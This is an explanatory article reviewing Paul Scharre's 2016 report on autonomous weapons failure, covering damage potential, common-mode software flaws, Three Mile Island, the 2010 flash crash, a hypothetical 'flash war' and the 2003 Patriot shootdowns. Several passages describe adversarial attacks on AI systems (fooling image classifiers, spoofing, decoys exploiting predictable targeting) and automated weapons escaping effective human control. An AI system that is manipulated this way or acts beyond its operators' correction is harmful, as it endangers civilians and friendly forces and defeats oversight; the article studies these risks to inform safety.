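# "Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk": Paul Scharre's 2016 report on how autonomous weapons could fail

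## What the report argues: four radar-hunting weapons compared

Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) is a report on what could happen when an autonomous weapon goes wrong. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it on 29 February 2016. An autonomous weapon here is one that, once someone activates it, selects and engages targets that no human has individually chosen. Scharre asked whether a military could use such weapons safely, and set aside the legal and moral questions that much of the writing on them addresses. He concluded that even a reliable autonomous weapon carries a different kind of risk from a weapon that needs human approval for each attack, because it could do far more damage before anyone stopped it.

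Scharre led a reconnaissance team in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to CNAS's profile page, *Paul Scharre*. He later led the Department of Defense working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The directive's stated purpose was to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, the department's term for force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The 2016 report uses the same vocabulary.

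The report is part of a series from the Ethical Autonomy Project, which CNAS (2014) announced that October with Scharre, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Ben FitzGerald of CNAS as co-directors. Campaigners were already calling for a ban on "killer robots", and governments had begun to discuss the weapons at the United Nations. The project was meant to help all sides think through the issue. The MacArthur Foundation's grant record, *Center for a New American Security*, lists $100,000 over two years for the work. Earlier papers in the series covered definitions, the idea of "meaningful human control" and the UN talks.

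Scharre compared the risk of using an autonomous weapon with the risk of using an equivalent weapon that keeps a person in charge of approving targets. To isolate that difference, he assumed that the autonomous weapon does its basic job under most conditions, and that a commander could lawfully use it in at least some places, such as under the sea, where there are no civilians. He admitted that people could contest this. But these assumptions favor autonomous weapons, which makes his argument harder to dismiss. Even someone who accepts them and expects machines to identify targets better than soldiers do still has to deal with the rare cases when the machine is wrong.

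Scharre's 2016 statement that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist" is now dated. According to the position paper *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, new fully autonomous weapons were in development by 2024, and the Pentagon's Replicator programme promised swarms of cooperating AI weapons.

### Control, risk and damage potential

Scharre's report classifies weapons by what a human can still do once the machine is running, a scheme it keeps from Scharre and Horowitz's *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015). A semi-autonomous weapon, with a human "in the loop", waits for approval before each engagement. A supervised autonomous weapon, with a human "on the loop", engages on its own unless a watching human intervenes. A fully autonomous weapon, with the human "out of the loop", engages on its own and nobody can intervene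 in time.

Whether a system is fully autonomous or supervised doesn't depend on how intelligent it is. A household thermostat is fully autonomous while its owner is out, but supervised if the owner can watch and reset it from a phone. Speed matters more to whether a person has real control. An attentive person can use the steering wheel to control a self-driving car at walking pace, but Scharre writes that the wheel gives an inattentive person "merely the illusion of control" in dense traffic at highway speed.

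Scharre defines failure as a loss of effective control, meaning that the system no longer behaves as its operator intended. The cause may be a software bug, a hacker, an unusual environment or the operator's own mistake. Risk combines the probability of such a failure with its consequences. Operators can reduce the risk by predicting where the system will fail and not using it there, and by correcting it when their prediction is wrong. Failures are harder to predict in a complex system, and the operator of a fully autonomous one can't correct them. Scharre does not believe that testing can reduce the probability of failure to zero, so he bases most of his argument on the consequences.

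Scharre measures the consequences of a failure by damage potential, the total harm a failing system could do before a human corrects it or it stops. This depends first on inherent hazard, the harm the system can do if it performs its task wrongly, given the task and the setting. A machine that drops one-ton bombs is far more hazardous than one that fires a taser, and a weapon that hunts people is more hazardous to civilians than one that hunts only radars. Damage potential also depends on how many wrong attacks the weapon can make before the failure is corrected, which is determined by the time to correction and the weapon's speed of engagement, and limited by its ammunition. Geographic reach affects how many wrong targets it can find. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of ordnance and a small drone with a pistol could both be fully autonomous, but the bomber would have a far greater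 damage potential.

Scharre puts all this in words. A simple formula, which is a restatement and not his own, captures most of it:

*damage potential* = *h* × min(*r* × *t*, *m*)

Here *h* is the harm from one wrong engagement, *r* is the number of wrong engagements per hour, *t* is the number of hours until somebody corrects the weapon or it stops, and *m* is the number of shots it carries. Greater reach raises *r* because a weapon that covers more ground encounters more things it could mistake for a target. Suppose a drone carries eight missiles and attacks a wrong target every half hour. If a supervisor halts it after an hour, it makes two wrong strikes. If nobody can halt it, it fires all eight missiles in four hours. If an operator has to approve each shot and recognises the mistake after the first, it makes only one wrong strike.

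### Four weapons, one faulty seeker

Scharre's main example considers the same fault in four weapons that attack enemy radars. Two of the weapons exist and two are hypothetical, but all four could carry the same targeting software and the same seeker, the sensor that guides a weapon to its target. Scharre imagines that the software in each begins to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

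| Weapon | What the human chooses | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could hit | Last chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A specific radar | About 4.5 minutes | One | Before each launch |
| Harpy loitering munition | An area to search | Over 2.5 hours | One | Before launch; recall may be impossible |
| Drone that asks for approval | Each target the drone finds | Hours, but minutes for each missile | One per approval | Before each shot |
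| Drone that does not ask | An area to search | 8 to 24 hours | As many as its missiles allow | Before launch |

Scharre counts the HARM, or high-speed anti-radiation missile, as semi-autonomous, although it operates without human control after launch, because a person has chosen the target radar and the missile has too little time and too narrow a view to search for another. A missile with a faulty seeker can hit the wrong object only if that object is within its view during the short time the seeker is active, and the operator can stop firing after one bad shot.

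The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), flies a search pattern and dives into a radar when it finds one. Operators need only a rough idea of where the radars might be; IAI advertises on its product page that the Harpy can be launched "without prior intelligence on the target's location". A faulty Harpy can therefore search a wide area for hours and may come across something it should not attack.

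The flight times are rough estimates. Scharre and Horowitz divided each weapon's maximum range by its top speed, using 90 kilometres and 1,200 kilometres an hour for the HARM, and 500 kilometres and 185 kilometres an hour for the Harpy. A Harpy flying below top speed might stay up longer than the 2.7 hours this gives, and the U.S. Air Force's *AGM-88 HARM* (2020) lists the missile's range only as "30 plus miles". But the Harpy's estimated flight time is some 36 times the HARM's, so the comparison still holds. The gap has since widened, as IAI's partner Palladyne AI says the current Harpy can fly missions of up to nine hours. IAI's *MSL HARPY NG Brochure* (2025) still presents it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system".

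Scharre says the Harpy has the greater damage potential of the two because it is more likely to find a wrong target. Strictly, that is a difference in probability, since each weapon can destroy at most one wrong target (*m* is one for both in the formula above). The worst case grows when several Harpies are in the air together, because a crew that learns of the first mistake may be unable to call back the rest.

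The two drones better isolate the effect of autonomy, because they differ only in whether a human must approve each attack. Both would search a wide area for hours and carry several missiles. One would radio the target's data to a human controller, perhaps with an image of the target and its surroundings, and would fire a HARM-like missile only after the controller agreed. If that missile went astray, it would have only a few minutes of flight, and the controller could refuse every later request. The other drone, if it failed, would keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, possibly over thousands of miles. Autonomy therefore makes the worst case more damaging, and Scharre calls this higher damage potential "intrinsic" to autonomous weapons. The drone comparison supports his claim, but the single-shot Harpy supports it only when crews launch several.

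Scharre's four-way table also lacks a loitering munition that needs human approval to attack, so a reader who compares the HARM with the Harpy cannot separate the effect of long loitering from the effect of missing approval. IAI now offers such a weapon, the smaller Mini Harpy, which is available either as fully autonomous or with a human in the loop.

The advantage of the drone that asks for approval before attacking depends on how well a human can judge the request. Scharre concedes in a footnote that the human needs enough information to make a real decision and must not approve attacks automatically. A controller who sees only a symbol marked "enemy radar", generated by the same faulty software that picked the target, has little reason to refuse.

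Someone firing a HARM can consider whether the particular radar being targeted stands next to an apartment block, but someone launching a Harpy or the fully autonomous drone can judge only whether attacking radars in that area is acceptable in general.

In Scharre's most worrying case, a drone correctly identifies an enemy radar, destroys it, and perhaps starts a war. Launching a Harpy already amounts to a decision to use force, because it does not come back, so nobody would send one out on patrol. But a government in a tense standoff might well send a drone that can return to patrol a disputed area, since it would put no pilot at risk, react quickly to an attack, and be able to defend itself if the enemy jammed its radio link. Sending such a drone, Scharre writes, could mean delegating "the decision to initiate hostilities itself". A more accurate seeker would not help, because the mistake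 lies in the timing and politics of the strike, which a seeker does not measure.

A failing weapon can also do harm without firing. Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, with comparing such a weapon to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys commands. An armed drone that ignores its operators could keep its own side out of an area, much as a minefield would.

### When every copy has the same flaw

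Scharre asks militaries to add up the damage potential of every weapon of a type in operation at once. A military would own hundreds or thousands of identical machines running identical software. If one has a flaw, the others almost certainly have it too, and an enemy who learns to exploit one can exploit them all. Scharre argues that people are "idiosyncratic", so although one soldier may make a terrible mistake, thousands of soldiers across a battlefield are very unlikely to make the same one in the same way.

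In a hypothetical case, 1,000 human operators each face one decision and err independently with a probability of 1%, while 1,000 identical machines have a 1% chance of sharing a flaw that makes them all err. The expected number of errors is ten for both groups. The human total will nearly always be close to ten, and it will exceed 20 in fewer than two of every 1,000 trials. The machines have a 99% chance of making no errors and a 1% chance of making 1,000, which is practically impossible for the humans.

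This explains why Scharre can accept that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than a human-controlled one, yet still call it more dangerous. If the chance of the shared flaw were 0.1%, the machines would make one error on average, compared with the humans' ten, but they could still make 1,000 in one day. Which is preferable depends on whether 1,000 errors in one day are worse than the same number spread over a long war, and often they are. An army can absorb scattered accidents, but it may not survive its own weapons attacking it along a whole front, and a burst of mistaken strikes in a crisis could start a war that a single strike would not.

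Eight American F-22 fighters had a shared flaw that made them lose all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The flight nearly ended in catastrophe. The engineers knew about the date line, but their testing had not caught its effect on the software. All eight aircraft already had the flaw, and they failed together because they met the trigger together, a condition missing from the invented numbers. Machines scattered over a battlefield meet different conditions, so a shared flaw need not make them all fail at once unless the trigger is something common, like a date, or an enemy deliberately creates it everywhere.

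Scharre's case for human operators is weaker than he makes it seem, because soldiers share training, doctrine, orders and equipment, all of which can push them towards the same mistake. His own report gives the example of the Patriot air defence crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. An Army investigation criticised them for a culture of "trusting the system without question". This risk is greatest for the weapons he prefers. If the 1,000 operators in the invented example used targeting software with the shared flaw, and each independently caught nine false targets in ten, the flaw would lead to about 100 wrong attacks. If they had learned to trust the software and caught only one in ten, it would lead to about 900. Human operators therefore protect against mass failure only if they judge independently, which a military has to train them to do and which they can stop doing.

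Using different software can also make the machines' worst case smaller. Suppose the 1,000 machines run ten separately written programs, 100 machines to each, and each program has its own 1% chance of a flaw. The expected number of errors is still ten. The chance that at least one group fails rises to nearly 10%, but one flaw now disables 100 machines instead of 1,000. This works only to the extent that the programs are independent, and programmers who share a specification, a supplier or a set of training data may well repeat each other's mistakes. Scharre discusses the general problem as common-mode failure, the engineering term for one event defeating several systems that had seemed independent.

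Limits on ammunition, area and time are more dependable because they hold whatever the flaw is. In 2012 the Department of Defense required that a weapon complete its engagements within the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask a human before continuing. Scharre, too, thinks the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if operators use them only in limited, controlled settings. But these limits make a fully autonomous drone less useful. The main reason to want one is to search a wide area for hours with no radio link, and a drone limited to one missile, a few square miles and ten minutes can do little that a HARM can't already do.

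## Why failures are expected: Three Mile Island and the 2010 flash crash

Damage potential measures how bad a failure could get, but Scharre also has to show that failures will happen, even in carefully tested weapons. He relies on the theory of normal accidents from the American sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that some technologies have accidents because of the way their parts connect, even when nobody has been careless. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be very rare.

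In Perrow's theory, a system is complex when its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled when one failure sets off the next too quickly for anyone to react. A system with only one of these properties is usually manageable. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so when two departments interfere with each other, there is time to fix the problem. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and its engineers know which failures they have to prevent. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small faults can combine into a failure its operators have never seen and cause damage before they understand it.

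Even if engineers test every part of a machine, they can't test every combination of parts. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs that might interfere, and more than 166 million groups of three. Software errors make this worse. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at those low rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's software, but that program had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre considers the same process unworkable for much larger ones.

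Rare accidents become likely when a system runs often enough. If each use carries an independent chance *p* of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. Over that many flights, the engineers' figure gives a 74% chance of at least one loss, and the managers' figure gives about 0.1%.

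By the same formula, anything that can fail, even a toaster, will almost certainly have an accident if people use it for long enough. Scharre's claim that accidents are "inevitable" is therefore of little use by itself to a military, which needs to know how often they will happen. His more useful point is that nobody can reliably predict that rate for a complex system. But without the rate, the theory can't show that autonomous weapons would fail often enough to rule them out. Scholars of high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous systems with very few accidents, are more optimistic about what training and vigilance can achieve.

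### Three Mile Island, checked against the regulator

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down on 28 March 1979. It had two separate water circuits. High-pressure water in the first circuit carried heat from the core to the second, where water boiled into steam that drove a turbine. If the second circuit stops removing heat, the first gets hotter and its pressure rises.

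Scharre, following Perrow, starts with a leaky seal. Moisture from it got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps vital for cooling the reactor. The plant automatically stopped the turbine and started its emergency pumps. But someone had left a valve closed, which blocked the emergency water, and a repair tag on the control panel hid the valve's warning light. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. The core kept producing heat, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. This valve stuck open, its indicator light failed, and a third of the water in the core escaped. According to Scharre, all of this happened within 13 seconds. The operators discovered the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes.

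The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a preliminary chronology in *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), eight days after the accident. The chronology supports Scharre's times for the discovery of the two valve faults, but it differs from his account on the order and speed of some other events.

| Time after the pumps stopped | NRC's chronology | Scharre's account |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 seconds | The relief valve opens | It opens after the reactor shuts down |
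| 9–12 seconds | The reactor shuts down | It shuts down before the relief valve opens |
| 12–15 seconds | The relief valve should close | The valve sticks open |
| 2 minutes | Emergency core cooling starts | It starts within 13 seconds |
| 4½ minutes | An operator stops one emergency cooling pump | Not described |
| 8 minutes | Emergency water reaches the second circuit | The same |
| 2.3 hours | An operator isolates the relief valve | 2 hours and 20 minutes |

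A third of the water took about 100 minutes to escape, not 13 seconds. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* attributes the loss of the pumps only to a mechanical or electrical failure and doesn't mention a seal, though the probable trigger was water leaking into the air lines that controlled some of the valves.

Scharre also writes that the reactor shut down by dropping "graphite control rods" into the core, but the rods were not graphite. Liu, Neimark and Jackson (1989), in *Metallurgical Reactions Involving Ag-ln-Cd Control Rod Assemblies*, examined pieces recovered from the reactor, which contained an alloy of silver, indium and cadmium, metals that stop the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Graphite mainly slows neutrons down, which helps keep the reaction going in some kinds of reactor. The mistake does not affect Scharre's argument.

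The relief valve's indicator light was working, although Scharre says it had failed. It showed only that the electric power holding the valve open was off, which meant the valve had been commanded to close. The operators wrongly took this to mean that it had closed. A screen could mislead an operator supervising a weapon in the same way if it showed "ceasefire" as soon as the order went out, even if the weapon was still firing.

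Scharre is too generous when he says that the operators "simply could not have known better". The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and under one of the plant's procedures, 200°F was a sign that the valve was open. The operators discounted the reading because a slight leak had kept that pipe hot for some time. They then made a worse mistake by cutting the flow from the emergency core cooling, which had started automatically and was pumping water into the first circuit, because a misleading gauge made the circuit look too full. If they had left the pumps running, the accident would probably have been minor.

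At Three Mile Island, an automatic system responded correctly and people turned it off. The NRC told plants with the same make of reactor to ensure that operators did not override automatic safety actions. Scharre uses the accident to show that people can fail to control a complex machine they are supervising. It does show that, but it fits poorly with his wider argument that the human limits the damage.

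The accident was also easier to foresee than the theory suggests. Water had leaked into the same control lines at least twice before, and a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. The closed valve that is prominent in Scharre's account distracted the operators but had no significant effect on the outcome. The core began to overheat only after about an hour and three-quarters, so the operators had time to act, but they misunderstood what was happening. In Scharre's concept of damage potential, the time to correction includes the time people need to work out what has gone wrong, which can be long even when they are at the controls. The accident had no detectable health effects, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

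### From pipes to software

Software can fail unexpectedly without a mechanical fault such as a stuck valve, as it did in eight F-22s at the international date line. Scharre's source for that story is a retired Air Force general's remarks on CNN in 2007, which are weak evidence for the technical cause.

Neural networks, programs that learn from large sets of examples instead of following written rules, are harder to check because even their designers may not understand how they reach an answer. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune reported that they had made patterns to fool image classifiers. The patterns resembled static or wavy lines, but the classifiers were more than 99.6% confident that they were animals or other objects. A weapon would be unlikely to come across such a pattern by chance, but an enemy could make one. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but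 researchers could still fool leading models with specially altered pictures in 2025, and there is little reason to think the models of 2026 are immune.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes and then rebounded, all in less than half an hour. Scharre uses the crash to show what can happen when competitors' automated systems interact at speeds no human can follow.

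The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two US market regulators, published a joint explanation that September. A large investor had set a program to sell futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program adjusted its pace to the trading volume of the previous minute and ignored price and time. High-frequency traders, whose own programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth with each other. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster even though few real buyers were left. The sale took 20 minutes, when it would normally have taken several hours.

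In this account, each program did roughly what its owner had built it to do, and the damage came from how the programs interacted, as Perrow's theory would predict. The market was also much more tightly coupled than Three Mile Island, because the programs reacted to each other far faster than a person can read a price.

But the regulators' explanation came into question in April 2015, when American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the market. They alleged that he had placed large sell orders he meant to cancel, so that other traders' programs would respond to the apparent surge in selling by lowering their prices. A senior official at the futures regulator said this conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that helped cause the crash. Scharre considers neither explanation complete and thinks several causes probably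 combined.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement. The plea established that he had manipulated the market, but no court had to decide how much of the crash he caused. Andrei Kirilenko and three colleagues studied the exchange's transaction records and reported in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017 that the high-frequency traders had not changed their pattern of trading as prices fell. This fits Scharre's reading, in which ordinary behaviour became harmful under unusual conditions, better than the idea that the traders' programs suddenly went wrong.

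### From a flash crash to a "flash war"

A nuclear plant's workers all want it to run safely, but a weapon has an enemy who wants it to fail. Scharre calls the added danger adversarial risk. Part of it comes from secrecy. Rival traders do not show each other their algorithms, and rival militaries certainly won't, so neither side can test its system against the one it will meet. An enemy can also break into a weapon's software, or feed it false data, which Scharre calls spoofing. Or he can exploit the software's predictable reactions without tampering with it, which Scharre calls behavioral hacking. For instance, an enemy who knew that a drone attacked every radar of a certain type could put a decoy radar beside something the drone's owners would never want to hit. Scharre suggests that Sarao's trading may be another example of behavioral hacking.

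Commanders need an autonomous weapon to be predictable so they can tell where it is safe to use, but the more predictable it is, the easier it is for an enemy to trick through behavioral hacking. A designer might try to make the weapon predictable only to its own side, but that depends on keeping secrets from an enemy who can watch the weapon in action and perhaps capture one.

Competition also reduces the time people have to notice a mistake. A military that fears a faster opponent has reason to automate more of its own decisions, and the opponent then has reason to do the same. Scharre concludes that unexpected interactions between autonomous systems, or hacking, could lead to a "flash war" that quickly spirals out of human control. He uses the phrase only once in his report and does not say how such a war would unfold. In a hypothetical case, two countries' drones are patrolling the same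 disputed waters. One drone jams the other's radar as a precaution, the second treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires, and nearby drones on both sides respond according to their own rules. Each government then learns that the other side has attacked, although neither government decided to fight.

In some respects the comparison with the stock market understates the danger. The steepest fall of the flash crash ended after the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Regulators then introduced more circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when a price moves too quickly. Sudden falls still happen, but the breakers do halt trading, as they did more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. War has no referee who can stop both sides or undo the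 sinking of a ship. Scharre made this point in 2016 and again in Foreign Policy (2018), where he wrote that battlefields "lack these fail-safes".

Yet weapons interact much less than trading programs do. Thousands of programs can watch the same price and respond to each other many times a second, at almost no cost. A drone has to be within range of its target, its missile takes time to arrive, and it soon runs out of missiles. A chain reaction could still happen among forces that are already close together, but it is hard to see how one could spread across a whole theatre of war in seconds. Cyber weapons are more like trading programs, because they need no travel time or ammunition. Even after an automated clash, leaders would usually have to decide whether to go on fighting. They might decide badly, under pressure and with poor information, but this would take longer than the flash crash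 did.

There is no record of a flash war. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), there is no record of any other accidental war either, and accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. This is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because people decided how to respond to those accidents, and by definition they cannot do so in a flash war.

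### How later work used the idea

Horowitz and colleagues developed the warning by distinguishing accidental escalation, in which a malfunction or mistake produces an act that the state did not intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts on purpose without realising that it has crossed an opponent's red line. A flash war could involve both. One side's drone might fire because of a fault, and the other side's drones might respond as their government wanted, without anyone having foreseen how the first government would interpret the response. They thought that fighting at machine speed could make unintended escalation more likely, but also that well-designed automation could give leaders more time in a crisis. Their analysis makes the argument clearer, but the evidence is still mostly analogy and reasoning.

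*Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, describes its own reasoning about autonomous weapons in crises as "educated guesses", but argues that waiting for the technology to mature would be riskier. That is a fair reason to think about flash wars early, though it doesn't show how likely they are.

*AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 study by the American defence research organisation CNA, was more sceptical. It found that common fears about the technology either did not match its state at the time or ignored the larger process through which militaries use force, and it judged the real risk behind those fears to be low. But it described that risk in terms of outcomes such as civilian casualties and friendly fire. A flash war could begin with the destruction of a few unmanned aircraft, which would barely affect such a measure.

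Writers on AI risk have since extended the accident argument beyond weapons. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) warned that machine learning is fragile in ways that could cripple financial markets and power plants as well as weapons. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) cites Perrow on how minor failures can combine into a catastrophe. He also uses the flash crash as a precedent for the gradual loss of human control over society, a much slower process than a flash war, because the crash took minutes but followed years in which traders handed the market over to algorithms. Chin acknowledges that the crash killed no one and did not reduce human autonomy. He repeats the regulators' account that a single large order triggered the crash, omits the later dispute about Sarao, and adds no new case in which automated systems escalated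 a conflict.

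## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns and the later comparison with Aegis

Scharre's main evidence from real weapons comes from the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. Scharre treats both shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it. The two accidents involved different modes, which affects what conclusions they can support.

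### The Tornado

Scharre dates the first shootdown to 24 March. The British Ministry of Defence, in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), puts it at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. A Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system sent a coded signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men on board the Tornado.

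Scharre writes that "three separate, independent systems failed": the software that identified the target, the IFF and the human operator. But the British findings suggest that the three were not independent. Patriot's software treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and a reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented the wrong classification. The crew had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. A single fault in the Tornado's IFF, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, therefore contributed to all three failures.

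If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million times. But if the first safeguard's failure usually causes the other two to fail, all three fail together closer to once in 100 times.

The British inquiry also criticised the criteria in Patriot's software, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could communicate only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. Scharre writes in *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, that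 a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to "ready". They apparently wanted a second check before any shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed on 2 April. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who led the Army's work on Patriot crews' vigilance after the shootdowns.

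In Scharre's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers brought to ready, meaning only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which the officer either did not know or forgot, so the order had the effect of an order to fire. The interceptor, which destroys its target by hitting it, switched on its seeker near the end of its flight. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

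In 2016 Scharre offered the seeker explanation only as a possibility, because Army investigators had not established why the missile hit the jet. His source was correspondence with Hawley, so Hawley's firmer account a year later does not independently confirm it. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and doubted that the launch crew knew for certain they had hit a jet.

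Scharre later writes that "humans were in the loop for both engagements". By his own definitions, this is true only of the Tornado shootdown, where the Patriot crew had to approve the shot and did. The second battery was in automatic mode, so its humans were only on the loop. An officer's order set off the launch, but nobody approved an attack on that target, and the people who could have aborted the missile didn't. The two accidents therefore show one failure of each kind of human control.

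According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. That conclusion fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown, in which an operator made the final decision.

### Two shootdowns among millions of encounters

Patriots made 11 engagements in the campaign, and 18% of them were against the two friendly jets. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, all of which the Patriots destroyed, according to the U.S. Army (2004). But coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties, so a pilot's risk of being shot down by a Patriot was about one in 20,500 per flight.

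Scharre quotes the Defense Science Board's estimate that possible observations of friendly aircraft were "in the millions", which is plausible but imprecise. He puts the number of batteries at 60, while the Army counted 54 (41 American and 13 from coalition partners). With 54 batteries and 41,000 flights, there are about 2.2 million pairings of a battery with a flight. Most aircraft never came near most batteries, but a radar can observe the same aircraft many times in one flight.

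He uses it to show how a safe-sounding weapon can be dangerous. Suppose tests show that a system wrongly attacks a friend once in 10,000 encounters. A policymaker might well accept a weapon that is right 99.99% of the time. But over one million encounters the expected number of shootdowns is

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100,

and over several million it is in the hundreds, as Scharre says. The real Patriot did far better than this. Two shootdowns in a million encounters is one in 500,000, a fiftieth of the rate in the example, and Army investigators still called its record "unacceptable".

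Testing to that standard is close to impossible. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 realistic trials without an error. To show that it is below one in a million, which would keep the expected number of shootdowns in the example under one, they need about three million. Even then, the result would apply only to the conditions they tested, which might not include a false track from radars in an unusual arrangement.

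### Did people prevent something worse?

Scharre argues that people kept the two shootdowns from growing into mass fratricide by quickly regaining control and halting the system. A fully autonomous Patriot, he writes, could have gone on attacking friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. Because this case is hypothetical, the evidence for it can only be indirect. On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, killing no one. Patriot batteries had also repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. Both facts suggest that the mistake behind the Tornado's loss could have recurred, whereas Scharre thinks the chain of events that killed the F/A-18 pilot was probably too rare to repeat.

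It is less clear who prevented further shootdowns. The crew approved the first shot, and the precaution that followed did not stop the second. According to Hawley, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. There were no further launches in the campaign. The restriction protected friendly pilots but in effect took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley adds that, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came.

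The most effective intervention came from commanders outside the batteries, who had days to react. They could also have switched off a Patriot that fired automatically, because a battery on the ground has soldiers beside it. Scharre's comparison applies much better to a drone that nobody can reach. He doesn't say how many false targets the operators refused to fire at, so we can't measure how much they contributed. The Patriot record makes his claim plausible, but it doesn't establish that human approval of each shot prevented a massacre.

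### Can a disciplined organisation do better?

The Army had plenty of warning. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of relying on Patriot's automatic mode, and a senior member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns told him the paper had "predicted everything". After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut the training and experience of its crews instead of acting on such warnings. A better-run organisation might have avoided both accidents, as scholars of high-reliability organisations would expect.

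Scharre's best example of such an organisation is the US Navy's submarine force. It lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. After losing the USS Thresher in 1963, the Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme that inspects and tests every component critical to a submarine's safety, from design to repair. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 more submarines by 2003, when an admiral described the results to Congress. It lost only one, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Submarines also improved in other ways, so SUBSAFE may not account for the whole improvement.

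Scharre doubts that this would transfer to autonomous weapons. Submariners are a small, specialised community, most of the US military doesn't work as they do, and the Soviet and Russian submarine fleets have had far more accidents. He considers it "effectively impossible" to hold every autonomous weapon in many countries to the same standard. Also, SUBSAFE checks parts against technical specifications, but a weapon can meet its specifications and still attack the wrong target. The Tornado matched the criteria in Patriot's software, but those criteria were flawed.

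In his book, Scharre adds the findings of Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the safety of American nuclear weapons. Sagan had expected the high-reliability school to explain why none had gone off by accident. After finding a long series of close calls, he concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

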